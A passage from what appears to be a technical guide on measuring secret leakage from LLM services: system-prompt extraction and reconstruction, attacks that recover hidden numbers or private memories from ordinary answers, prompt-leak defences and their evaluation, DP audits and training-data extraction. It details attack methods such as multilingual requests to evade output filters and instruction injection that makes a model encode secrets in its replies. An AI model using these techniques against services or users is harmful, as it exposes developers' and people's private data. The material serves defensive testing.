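An outsider can't check an extracted prompt against the real one, and models can make prompts up. The usual test is to repeat the extraction several times and trust the text that the results share, since made-up text tends to vary between attempts.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito turned this idea into a confidence score. They sent up to 105 different requests to each service. A second model, trained on 16,000 extractions with known answers, read each reply alongside the others and estimated how much of the true prompt it contained. The attack then returned the reply with the highest estimate. When the estimate was above 90%, the extraction was right more than 90% of the time on every model they reported in detail except the small Alpaca-7B, where it was right 80% of the time. The attack cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4.

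These results are from 2023, but later work uses the same principle. *Just Ask* (2026) accepts an extraction if repeated requests of one type give stable results and different types give results with similar meanings. The second condition matters more because the model may invent the same prompt in reply to ten paraphrases of one request, so their agreement is little better evidence than a single reply. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also asked commercial services for their prompts in several languages to get around output filters, then translated the replies back into English and checked whether they agreed.

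Agreement can still mislead in two ways:

- A model may have a favourite invention, such as a generic description of a helpful assistant. If the outsider knows which model the service uses, she can send the same requests to that model from her own developer account, with no system prompt. Text that also comes out there is not evidence about the service.
- The service may be defending itself with a decoy. PromptKeeper answers suspicious requests from a dummy prompt, so several extractions could agree closely on the dummy.

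The outsider can also check her method on a service whose prompt is public. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did this with Claude 3, comparing the prompt they extracted with a public version of its system prompt.

### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

Some methods need no adversarial requests. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a model called output2prompt to work backwards from answers to the prompt. To recover a system prompt, they asked the assistant four ordinary questions, such as what it could be used for, and requested 16 short items in reply to each. A filter that looks for adversarial requests would not flag these questions. Output2prompt uses the 64 items to write the prompt that most plausibly produced them. They trained it on 25,000 invented system prompts and the answers they led to.

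In Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's main test, on short user prompts to Llama-2 Chat, the reconstructions scored 96.7 out of 100 for cosine similarity, but only 21.1% matched the original exactly. Using 256 answers instead of 64 made almost no difference. They treated similarity as the main measure because someone who wants to clone an app needs a prompt that works the same way, even if the wording differs.

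The similarity score is much weaker evidence that a secret leaked. Jiang and colleagues ran output2prompt against Llama 3.1 8B with 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. The reconstructions scored 90.9, but they still scored 83.0 when the model had no system prompt. System prompts resemble one another, so a model trained on thousands of them can write a typical one without any information about the target.

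A reconstruction can also score high while getting the secret wrong. Two versions of the airline's prompt that differ only in the maximum voucher, $200 or $500, are almost identical in meaning, so a reconstruction with the wrong figure will score almost as high as one with the right figure.

A developer can get better evidence by writing or collecting 99 other prompts for the same kind of assistant and checking whether the reconstruction is closer to the true prompt than to any of them. This happens by luck about 1% of the time, so if it happens for many of her hidden prompts, the API's answers contain information about those prompts. To test for one particular fact, she can use 99 alternatives that differ from the true prompt only in that fact.

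### When the tester suspects a particular prompt

A developer who believes that a rival has copied her prompt can test for this without extracting the rival's prompt, because a useful prompt changes the answers enough for someone to recognise it. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) propose Prompt Detective, which uses a statistical test to compare the answers produced under two system prompts. They found that even minor changes to a prompt lead to measurably different answers.

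She can run such a comparison as a permutation test, the shuffling method from the previous section:

1. Choose questions whose answers should depend on her prompt.
2. Put each question several times to the rival's service, and equally often to her own copy of the prompt on the same model with the same settings.
3. For each question, measure how far apart the two groups of answers are, and add up the distances.
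4. Apply the shuffling to each question separately. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a total at least as large as the original.

She shuffles within each question because answers to different questions differ for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The number of answers limits how small the p-value can be. With one question and three answers per group, there are only ten distinct ways to split the six answers, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. Five questions with three answers per group allow 100,000 splits.

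She also needs more answers when the prompts have more similar effects. Suppose half the answers under her prompt contain an apology. To detect a difference four times out of five at the 5% significance level, she needs about 36 independent answers per group if the other prompt raises that share to 80%, about 385 if it raises it to 60%, and about 1,560 if it raises it to only 55%.

A significant difference means that the rival uses a different prompt, model or settings. Finding no difference would support her suspicion, but it may only mean that she collected too few answers. The important error rate is therefore the chance that the test fails to detect a different prompt. She can estimate it by running the same test, with the same number of answers, against prompts that other people wrote for the same job.

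This error rate matters most when she checks many services. Suppose 2 of 102 services copied her prompt, and the test detects a different prompt 80% of the time. About 20 of the other 100 services will show no significant difference, as will both copies in most cases, so fewer than one in ten apparent matches is real. If the test detects 99.9% of different prompts, about 95% of apparent matches are real.

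Levin and colleagues' finding about minor changes also works against her, because the test may miss a rival who copied her prompt and edited one line. The ranking method helps here too, since an edited copy should still produce answers closer to her prompt's than to those of independently written prompts.

### Two large surveys of leaking prompts

Two studies have tried extraction on a large scale, and their headline figures are easy to misread. In the Nevan project, Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one API. They gave each model a system prompt containing the same random 16-character flag and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered part of the time by a researcher, then tried to obtain the flag. They counted a capture only if a reply contained the exact flag.

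The agent captured the flag from 296 of 363 models, which is the "eight in ten" in the title. Another 50 were still pending when the campaign ended, and the researchers discarded 17 that they could not test with text prompts. Excluding those 17, the share is about 86%. The agent also captured the flag from four models released after the researchers had fixed the list, for a total of 300.

A capture shows that a model revealed the flag at least once. The agent then moved on to other models, so a model that always reveals the flag and one that does so once in a thousand conversations each count as one capture. Serpa and colleagues did not repeat successful requests to measure a rate, and they reported no confidence intervals. They also warn against ranking the types of request by their number of captures, because the types that ran first were tried on all the easy models. Of the 300 captures,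 170 involved a language other than English and 119 of those involved French, but the agent tried French first.

The share of models that leak also does not measure the share of real services that leak, because the catalogue lists popular and obscure models alike. It often includes several versions from one family, which tend to behave alike, so an interval that treats the 363 entries as independent would be too narrow.

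The pending models include some of the strongest, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agent did capture the flag from older models by the same companies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the last stage, about 2,700 conversations produced one more capture. This suggests that the pending models are harder to attack, but it doesn't show that they are resistant, because an untried type of request could still work every time.

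The exact-match rule does not count partial leaks, and it can miss behaviour that could let an attacker check guesses about the flag. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a pending model, showed both and is still on the list of 50.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, studied custom GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store. They randomly sampled 5% of a list of 349,000 and could still reach 14,904 of the sampled GPTs. According to the abstract, 92.20% leaked their instructions, but the body of the paper gives 92.90%.

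The 92.90% comes from 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 GPTs, the totals for the nine categories, not from the 14,904. The researchers tested only 200 GPTs in each of the two categories for miscellaneous and unclassified GPTs. If those samples are typical, weighting the two categories by their full size would change the overall rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

| | Serpa and colleagues | Ogundoyin and colleagues |
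|---|---|---|
| What differed between targets | The model | The developer's instructions |
| What stayed the same | The system prompt and flag | The request |
| Attempts per target | Varied, until the first success | One request |
| Evidence of a leak | An exact copy of a known string | A yes-or-no score for the reply |
| Result | 296 captured, 50 pending, 17 discarded | 92.9% of about 4,648 |

The custom GPT study comes closer to measuring how often prompts leak, because every target received the same single request. But the researchers did not write the instructions, so they could not check replies against the true text, as a developer with a canary can, and some replies may be invented. When the researchers asked some of the GPTs which model they ran on, all those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The figure therefore mostly describes how those two models treated instructions from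 thousands of developers, and a developer who uses a current model can't use it to estimate her own risk.

### Testing a service that defends its prompt

If a service has a defence that changes its replies or blocks queries, the tester needs to know how it works to interpret her results. PromptKeeper, the defence by Jiang and colleagues, checks each reply before the user sees it. As the model writes, the service computes the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, given the hidden prompt and the user's question. Replies that depend on the prompt tend to score higher than replies written without it.

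To prepare the test, the provider scores replies written with the prompt and replies written without it, then fits a curve to each set of scores. For a new reply, PromptKeeper divides the height of the first curve at the reply's score by the height of the second. It treats the reply as leaking unless the ratio is low enough. The provider sets α, the share of leaking replies it is willing to let through. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 5%.

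Suppose the scores average −0.4 with the prompt and −1.0 without it, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.2. With α at 5%, the cut-off is −0.73. Replies that score below it reach the user, including about 91% of those written without the prompt.

The paper's "leaking" examples are replies to everyday questions with the prompt in place. Taken literally, a 5% tolerance means the test flags about 95% of such replies, even if they only follow the developer's instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that replies still followed the prompt well. A developer who adopts the method should count how many ordinary replies it replaces.

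When PromptKeeper flags a reply, it has the model write a new one from the dummy prompt. If the service streams its replies, PromptKeeper can switch to the dummy prompt partway through one. Jiang and colleagues also tested the guessing attack on services that refuse, using a hidden limit of 100 words and guesses between 20 and 200. A version that returned nothing when it detected a leak did so only for guesses near 100. With the dummy prompt, the model repeated every guess.

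Jiang and colleagues tested the defence with 16 adversarial requests and with output2prompt. These are the cosine similarities for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Setting | Adversarial requests | Ordinary questions (output2prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

An attacker using adversarial requests did no better than if the model had no hidden prompt, but replies to ordinary questions still revealed a little about the prompt. The two models tested had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the method needs the probabilities of the reply's tokens, which many commercial APIs don't provide to developers.

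AdvGuard, the defence by Nayan and colleagues, checks queries rather than replies. In their October 2026 tests, one in ten queries was an attack and the rest were harmless. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Against LeakAgent, an attack program that learns which requests work, it caught at least 94%, while two existing filters that check each query separately caught about 35% and 71%. AdvGuard added about 33 milliseconds per query.

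Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than that mixture. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, a false alarm rate of 3.4% means about 340 false alarms per attack. The rate was below 1% in most tests, which would still mean up to 100 false alarms per attack. All the test queries were in English, whereas more than half of the captures in the Nevan project involved another language. The four protected models were small open ones, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

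AdvGuard detects behaviour that looks like extraction, without checking whether anything leaked. Once its session-level check flags a session, it refuses all later queries in it. If a tester sends 500 queries in one session and AdvGuard blocks it after the fortieth, the remaining 460 are not evidence that the model keeps its prompt secret. A developer should measure the leak rate with the defence off and with it on, and report the number of blocked queries alongside both rates. The rate with the defence off matters because an attacker may find a way around it.

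### What to keep out of the prompt

Some secrets don't belong in a prompt, whatever the tests show. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, and to keep passwords, database connection details and similar data out of it.

Serpa and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that developers should enforce important rules outside the model, for example by checking its output. The airline's prompt can tell the assistant to offer vouchers of up to $200, but the booking system should reject any larger voucher, even if a customer has talked the assistant into promising it.

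## Testing whether ordinary answers betray a secret in the context

A developer can keep passwords out of the prompt, but an assistant that arranges meetings needs access to the calendar. Even if the assistant refuses to state a private fact, having that fact in its context may slightly change its other answers. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether an adversary can recover secrets from those differences, using only answers to ordinary requests.

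### Learning to read one model's answers

Their adversary plays the predicate game described earlier. She first sends contexts containing her own secrets to the same public model that the victim's assistant uses. Because she knows the secret behind each answer, she can train a second model, the decoder, to infer the secret from the answer. She then sends ordinary requests to the victim's assistant and gives the replies to the decoder. Only the provider sees her training queries, and she can use one decoder against every user of that model.

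In the main experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and told them never to reveal it. They then made 18 harmless requests, including ones for a list of random numbers, a recipe with exact measurements and a trivia quiz. For each model and number length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers to every request for each secret, at temperature 1. Most of the decoders were small open models that they fine-tuned on the answers for 800 of the secrets. They used another 100 for tuning and scored the decoders on the last 100.

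They also asked for the secret directly, sending each model five requests, from a polite question to a demand for the whole system prompt, with each of four secrets. All 160 attempts failed. Each model received only 20 of them, so by the earlier formula for clean tests, a model could still reveal its secret number in up to 14% of such calls.

The decoders did much better than the direct requests. They recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, one method chained requests. The adversary asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, and the decoder predicts the secret's first digit. The adversary then asks for 100 numbers that start with that digit, and so on. Chaining raised recovery from 44% to 82% on Opus but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini. For eight-digit numbers, the best decoder got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10%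 for guessing.

The decoders did no better than chance on numbers of four or more digits from two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Grok 4.1 Fast may not be completely resistant, because the paper also reports that seven of the eight models, all except GPT-5.4 nano, leaked the first digit of eight-digit numbers more than 30% of the time.

For two-digit numbers, every test number had also appeared in training, since only 100 exist. An attacker could train on all of them too, so the test is realistic, but the decoder may only have learned to recognize each number individually. For four-digit numbers, only five of the 98 test numbers had appeared in training, so the decoders must have learned something more general.

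These are best-case figures, because for each model and length Fairoze and colleagues report the request and decoder that leaked most. This selection matters little for a score of 82% but a lot for scores near chance. With 100 test secrets, the best of 100 decoders guessing at random would get a given digit right about 18% of the time, so the 19% for GPT-5.4 nano's first digit is weak evidence of a leak. As a control, Fairoze and colleagues trained the same decoders on shuffled secrets, and the advantage was never above 0.02.

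Lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. A test of more typical requests used 178 real user requests and a one-digit secret, with every digit deleted from the answers before decoding. One decoder still found Opus's secret 61.3% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was response length, which gave the digit 41.3% of the time. A filter that searches answers for the secret would find nothing in either case.

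The attack costs little when the secret is short. A full set of training queries for two-digit secrets cost $7.26 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $134 on Opus. The chained attack on four-digit secrets needed 200,000 queries, or about $5,000 on Opus.

### Measuring what remains unknown

Accuracy counts only the decoder's top guess. Fairoze and colleagues also report channel entropy, which measures how uncertain the decoder still is about the secret. For each digit of a secret, they take the probability p that the decoder gave the true digit and compute −log2 p. They average this over the test secrets, then add the averages across digit positions.

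A decoder that learns nothing gives every digit a probability of 1/10, and so scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit number. A perfect decoder scores 0. A confidently wrong decoder can score above 6.64, so a high score may mean only that the decoder is bad. The last column below converts each score into the probability the decoder typically gave the true number.

| Model | Channel entropy at two digits | Bits learned | Typical probability of the true number |
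|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 6.10 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4.58 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 3.70 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 3.55 | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 1.43 | 2.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 0.12 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 0.02 | 1.0% |
| No leak | 6.64 | 0 | 1% |

A decoder can identify all of Opus's numbers correctly and still have 2.06 bits of uncertainty if it ranks the true number first without being sure of it. The scores are upper limits on the uncertainty, because a better decoder could only reduce it.

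### When avoidance is the signal

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a value avoids it. Suppose the secret is 47 and a user asks for random two-digit numbers. A model with no secret that picked evenly would produce 47 about once in 100 numbers, while a model protecting 47 leaves it out. After 200 numbers, about 13 other values would also be missing by chance, but after 460 only about one would be. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so if the secret is one the model usually favours, its absence is noticeable sooner.

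They measure suppression as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the model produces the protected number and P(uniform) is how often it would by picking evenly. A value of 1 means that the number never appears. Opus scored 0.63, so it produced the secret a little over a third as often as chance would.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from contexts that contained several numbers, only one of them secret. Decoders recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret two-digit number 54% of the time and each of the other numbers 0.2% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When the secret was one line in a memory file among many other numbers, recovery from GPT-5.4 fell from 49% to 1%, but recovery from Gemini did not fall.

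Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leak and those that don't. Among the leaky models the order was unclear, and Opus suppressed less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

On Opus, the wording of the instruction also changed the result. A decoder got 64% of digits right with a long formal policy protecting the number, but 5% with a short instruction to keep it private. Stronger instructions can therefore make a secret easier to recover. However, the decoder was trained only on answers given under a third wording, and each test covered just ten secrets. A decoder trained on answers under the short instruction might have recovered more digits. On Gemini, the wording made little difference, with 66% to 71% of digits right.

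Suppression may not be the only cause of the leak. Fairoze and colleagues measured channel entropy in an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, and found that it fell from 2.91 bits before any training to follow instructions to 1.37 bits after all of it. So that training increased the leak, but most of the leak was already there.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect in prose. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but one story with the secret "lighthouse" was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A reader model then saw a secret word and two stories, and picked the story it thought was written with that secret. It was right 78% of the time for stories by Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing.

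When the instruction told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, the reader did worse than chance for most of them. On stories by GPT-5.4, it was right only 8.8% of the time. This is a large leak, because reversing the reader's choice gives the right answer 91.2% of the time. A tester who looks only for scores above chance would miss this leak.

Under this stricter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote stories set in lighthouses for at least ten of 15 secrets, but not when the secret was "lighthouse". No single story reveals the secret, but someone who sees all 15 could work it out by elimination.

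Secrecy instructions sometimes help, however. Without one, the reader was right at least 97% of the time for four of the five models Holtzman and West studied most closely. Asking the models not to reveal the word lowered this by 20 to 27 points for three of the four and made no difference to Opus. A model given a word and no reason to hide it will write about it, so the instruction removes a large signal and leaves a smaller one. A random number, by contrast, has little effect on a recipe until an instruction makes it matter.

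Telling a model not to mention something can also make it more likely to mention it, as *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a suppressed concept could still be recovered from models' internal states, though less easily than one the models had mentioned. A tester can't know in advance whether a model's answers will lean towards its secret or away from it, but a decoder trained on labelled answers can learn either pattern.

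### Stored memories

Real contexts contain facts about people more often than they contain random numbers, so Fairoze and colleagues ran a more realistic test using CIMemories, a benchmark that pairs invented user profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan. The benchmark also labels which facts would be inappropriate to share in each task (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026).

Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 memories about one invented user. A decoder then used the model's emails and other texts to predict whether each memory had been in the context. The researchers compared the decoder with a judge model that looks for memories the text openly repeats.

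| Method | Flags a memory that was there | Flags a memory that was not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder, default threshold | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Trained decoder, strict threshold | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.116 |
| Judge that reads the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The main comparison, 0.319 against 0.058, partly reflects the judge's caution. At the same false positive rate, the decoder finds 1.7 times as many memories as the judge. In one case, the decoder correctly predicted that the context held a memory of reading two books on adoption, although the email explained changes in productivity at work and never mentioned the books.

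With an advantage of 0.319, an attacker could not rely on a single guess. If one user in ten has a particular memory, the decoder at its default threshold would be right in only about 18% of the cases it flags.

The result covers one profile and one model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also notes that many CIMemories entries depend on one another and make little sense alone. Removing one memory can change how the model interprets another, so the answer may change for reasons other than the missing memory itself.

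A judge that looks only for repetition can also miss what a human reader would infer. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such inferences with newer models and no trained decoder. They combined ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress, and ten routine requests such as booking a hotel. The model's memory held 27 harmless statements about the person and three records that pointed to one attribute. A separate model then read the reply and guessed the sender's private attributes.

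They counted a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. As a negative control, they ran the same requests without the three records and subtracted the rate at which the reader still named the attribute. They also left out requests that the model could complete only by using the sensitive records.

| Model | Names the attribute | Names it, with a privacy instruction | Reader's first guess finds it | Reader's first guess, with a privacy instruction |
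|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 53.7% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 59.7% | 33.4% |

A test that searches for the word "diabetes" would give GPT-6.1 Sol a perfect score, though a reader could still infer the attribute in about a fifth of cases. Most clues came from unrequested help, such as a request for a small fridge for medication or a meal without added salt. Here the privacy instruction reduced the leak on every model, because it told the model to leave such details out. With more reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute less often, but the reader could still infer it almost as often.

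The 950 cases share ten people and ten attributes, so they provide less information than 950 independent tests. The leak rates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a correlation of 0.71 across attribute-request pairs, which suggests that leak rates depend a lot on which attributes and requests a tester chooses.

This test assumes a passive reader. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can insert instructions into an assistant's input can make the model encode a secret in a feature of its reply chosen in advance, so the attacker doesn't need a trained decoder.

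### Answers that share a context

Fairoze and colleagues describe the adversary in their formal game as optimal. It combines several answers by multiplying their probabilities under each possible value of the predicate and picking the value with the larger product. Multiplying is correct only if the answers are independent given the predicate's value.

If each request uses a fresh session, the answers are independent given the whole context. But the predicate fixes only one fact about the context. The rest is unknown to the adversary and influences all the answers, so they are not independent given the predicate alone.

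Suppose the predicate is whether the assistant's stored memories of a user mention an illness, and the adversary looks at whether a reply offers a phone call. For half of the users with such a memory, the assistant offers a call in 90% of replies, and for the other half it does so in 10%, depending on what else it has stored. For users without such a memory, it offers a call in 50% of replies.

A single reply reveals nothing, because the chance of an offer is 50% in both groups. The product of single-reply probabilities is therefore the same for both values, however many replies the adversary collects. But suppose ten replies all offer a call:

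- With the memory, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.1^10, or about 0.174.
- Without it, the chance is 0.5^10, or about 0.00098.

The ten replies favour the illness by about 178 to 1. If exactly five of the ten offered a call, they would favour no illness by about 165 to 1. An adversary who multiplies the odds from each reply would get neither result.

Multiplying the odds from each reply can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the assistant offers a call in 90% of its replies to some users and 10% of its replies to the others, and the higher rate applies to 60% of users with the memory and 40% of users without it. The chance that a single reply offers a call is then 58% with the memory and 42% without. After ten offers in a row to one user, multiplying gives odds of (0.58/0.42)^10, or about 25 to 1. The true odds are only 1.5 to 1, and further replies can't raise them,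 because the replies show only that this user gets many offers.

The correct calculation multiplies within each context and then averages over the contexts:

L(b) = average, over contexts c in which the predicate has value b, of P(r_1 | c) × … × P(r_k | c)

Here r_1 to r_k are the replies. In the number experiments, the simple product is correct for a whole secret, because nothing else in the context varies. It is wrong for single digits and for memories, because the other digits or memories also vary. The method therefore isn't optimal in general, and a better one might recover more. The reported accuracies are still valid, because they come from secrets outside the training data.

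A developer can avoid the problem when she tests her own assistant:

1. Write several hundred contexts that look like real ones, and choose at random for each whether it contains the protected fact. If the fact always comes with others, the decoder may learn to detect those instead.
2. Send the same set of ordinary requests to every context, in fresh sessions and with the application's real confidentiality instruction.
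3. Train the decoder on all the answers from one context together, so that it can learn patterns across answers.
4. Choose the best request and decoder on a tuning set, then score only that choice on contexts that neither the decoder nor the tuning has used.
5. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, giving all the answers from one context the same label.

The sample size is the number of contexts. An accuracy of 60% on 100 test contexts has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, whether the developer collected one answer or fifty from each.

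### Examples with a differential privacy guarantee

Developers can get a formal privacy guarantee when the private context is a set of examples. Suppose the shop puts old support tickets into the prompt to show the model how to sort new ones, which is called in-context learning. The shop can split the old tickets into ten groups and have the model sort the new ticket once with each group. It then counts the votes for each label, adds random noise to the counts and returns only the winning label. Each old ticket can change only one vote, so with enough noise the answer satisfies differential privacy for every old ticket. This doesn't work for the consultant's calendar, because a useful reply may depend on a single entry.

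To audit a system that promises differential privacy, a tester attacks it and uses the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε. If that bound is higher than the promised ε, the guarantee is false.

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) insert a canary string into one example with probability one half. They use a fixed query to tell the model to return one label if it sees that exact string and another if it doesn't. The auditor guesses from the output whether the canary was there, and an accuracy of *a* corresponds to an ε of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

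They also tried defences without a guarantee, including a second model that checked every answer for private content. The checker stopped an attack that asked for all the examples, but the canary query still succeeded because its answer was an ordinary label with nothing private in it.

Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026), in *SnapAudit*, reduce the computation an audit needs by splitting the system into two stages. They run the model 10,000 times with the canary and 10,000 times without it, and store the results before adding any noise. Then they add noise to randomly chosen stored results to simulate 400,000 trials. Generating noise takes almost no computation, and they can reuse the stored results for every value of ε. The method requires control of the system, so an outsider can't use it.

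The table shows the ε that each audit measured. The embedding method turns each group's answer into a list of numbers, averages the lists and adds noise to the average.

| Promised ε | Voting, Choi and colleagues | Voting, Xia and colleagues | Embeddings, Choi and colleagues | Embeddings, Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.92 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
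| 4 | 0.92 | 3.93 | 1.10 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 7.88 | 2.02 | 5.61 |
| No limit | 2.51 | not tested | 3.11 | not tested |

In the last row, nothing limits the leak, but the audit still gives an ε of about 3 or less because the model sometimes answers the canary query wrongly. A low measured ε is therefore weak evidence of privacy.

Besides the simulation, the two audits differ in the models they used and, for voting, the data. Xia and colleagues also use the known shape of the noise to convert error rates into ε, which gives higher values than accuracy alone. Their conventional audit, with 10,000 full runs and no simulation, already measured an ε of 7.53 for voting when the promised ε was 8.

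Their audit found two faults in published designs. The usual formula for the amount of noise is unreliable at large ε, and voting with a promised ε of 16 had a measured ε of about 17.3. The embedding method's designers assumed that one example could move the average by at most 1. Two embeddings of length 1 can be 2 apart, so with T groups the average can move by up to 2/T. The assumption is safe with two or more groups, but with only one, the system adds half the necessary noise, and a promised ε of 1 had a measured ε of 1.50. Xia and colleagues also planted a common programming mistake, using the variance of the noise where the code expects its standard deviation. The audit detected it, measuring an ε of about 9.6 where 8 was promised.

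The 400,000 simulated trials all reuse the stored results, so they are not independent observations of the model. Running more simulations estimates the effect of the noise more precisely, but it can't show how the model would have answered in another 10,000 calls. Xia and colleagues therefore add a margin of error for the limited number of stored results. The margin is small when the model gives nearly the same result every time, as it did at temperature 0. The margin also assumes that calls are independent, which a tester using a busy commercial API can't take for granted.

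At high temperatures, the model's own randomness hides part of the leak. With the same guarantee of ε = 2 and the same noise, the measured ε for voting fell from 1.92 at temperature 0 to 1.36 at temperature 4.

Both audits cover a single answer, but the shop's customers can ask repeatedly. Promised values of ε add up by the composition rule described earlier, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives an exact form of that rule. Measured values are lower limits, and *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) explains that adding them across answers is invalid. It instead measures each answer with a related definition of privacy whose totals add up without loss. For example, if the shop stores the first noisy label and returns it for every identical request, 100 answers leak no more than one. Multiplying the measured ε by 100 would report a violation that doesn't exist.

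## Testing whether training text can be extracted

A tester can check whether a model reproduces its training text by entering the beginning of one of the texts and seeing whether the model returns the rest. The shop that fine-tuned a model on old support tickets could use this method to see whether the model completes a ticket with the customer's phone number.

### The standard test

In the usual test, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a known training text, sends the model the first 50, and has it write 50 more by greedy decoding. The text counts as extracted if all 50 match the original. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers routinely report the resulting extraction rate when they release a model. Some researchers use other lengths, such as 32 tokens for each part.

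Greedy decoding gives only one answer, so it can miss text that the model often produces when sampled. Hayes and colleagues show this with the open model Pythia 12B. For the first 36 tokens of one continuation, the correct token was the most probable one. The 37th correct token had rank 2, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the rest of the answer diverged. The standard test therefore recorded no extraction. But all the remaining correct tokens had rank 1, so a model that picked the right 37th token would probably finish the text. When each token is sampled from the 40 most probable, any one call has a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

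### Counting attempts

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how many calls an extraction takes. They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent calls produce it at least once with probability p or more. If one call produces it with probability p_z, the formula for repeated queries gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the Pythia example, an attacker needs 4 calls for even odds and 17 for a 95% chance.

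A tester who has the weights can compute p_z without sampling. She runs the model once over the whole text, reads the probability of each correct next token, and multiplies the 50 probabilities. This method, called teacher forcing, takes no more computation than the standard test. Hayes and colleagues compared it with 1,000 sampled answers for each of 250 texts, and the results agreed.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pythia models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With enough calls, sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step would extract up to 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. Higher rates are impossible with this method because a text cannot appear if any of its tokens falls outside those 40.

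The greedy rate can also overstate how much an attacker can extract by sampling with only a few calls. On the smaller model, an attacker who samples and wants a 50% chance of extracting each text needs more than 17 calls per text to match the number of texts that greedy decoding extracts. The two measures can also rank models differently. Hayes and colleagues found a higher greedy rate for Pythia 1B than for the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of calls.

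### A limit based on token ranks

The (n, p) measure still depends on the sampling settings. Liu and colleagues look for a limit that holds for all settings by basing (l,b)-inextractability on the highest probability that any single attempt can reach.

If the correct next token has rank r, then r − 1 other tokens are at least as probable, and changing the temperature never changes that order. The probabilities of all r tokens sum to at most 1, so the correct token, the least probable of them, has a probability of at most 1/r at any temperature.

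A caller can get close to 1/r by setting top-k to r, which removes all the less probable tokens, and raising the temperature, which makes the remaining ones almost equally likely. In the first section's example with k = 2, the probability of token B, which has rank 2, approaches 0.5 as the temperature rises. Liu and colleagues also recommend a high temperature in their main text, but the proof in their appendix mistakenly lets it fall towards 0, which would give the top token all the probability. The limit of 1/r holds either way.

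The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. It is therefore at most

1/r_1 × 1/r_2 × … × 1/r_l

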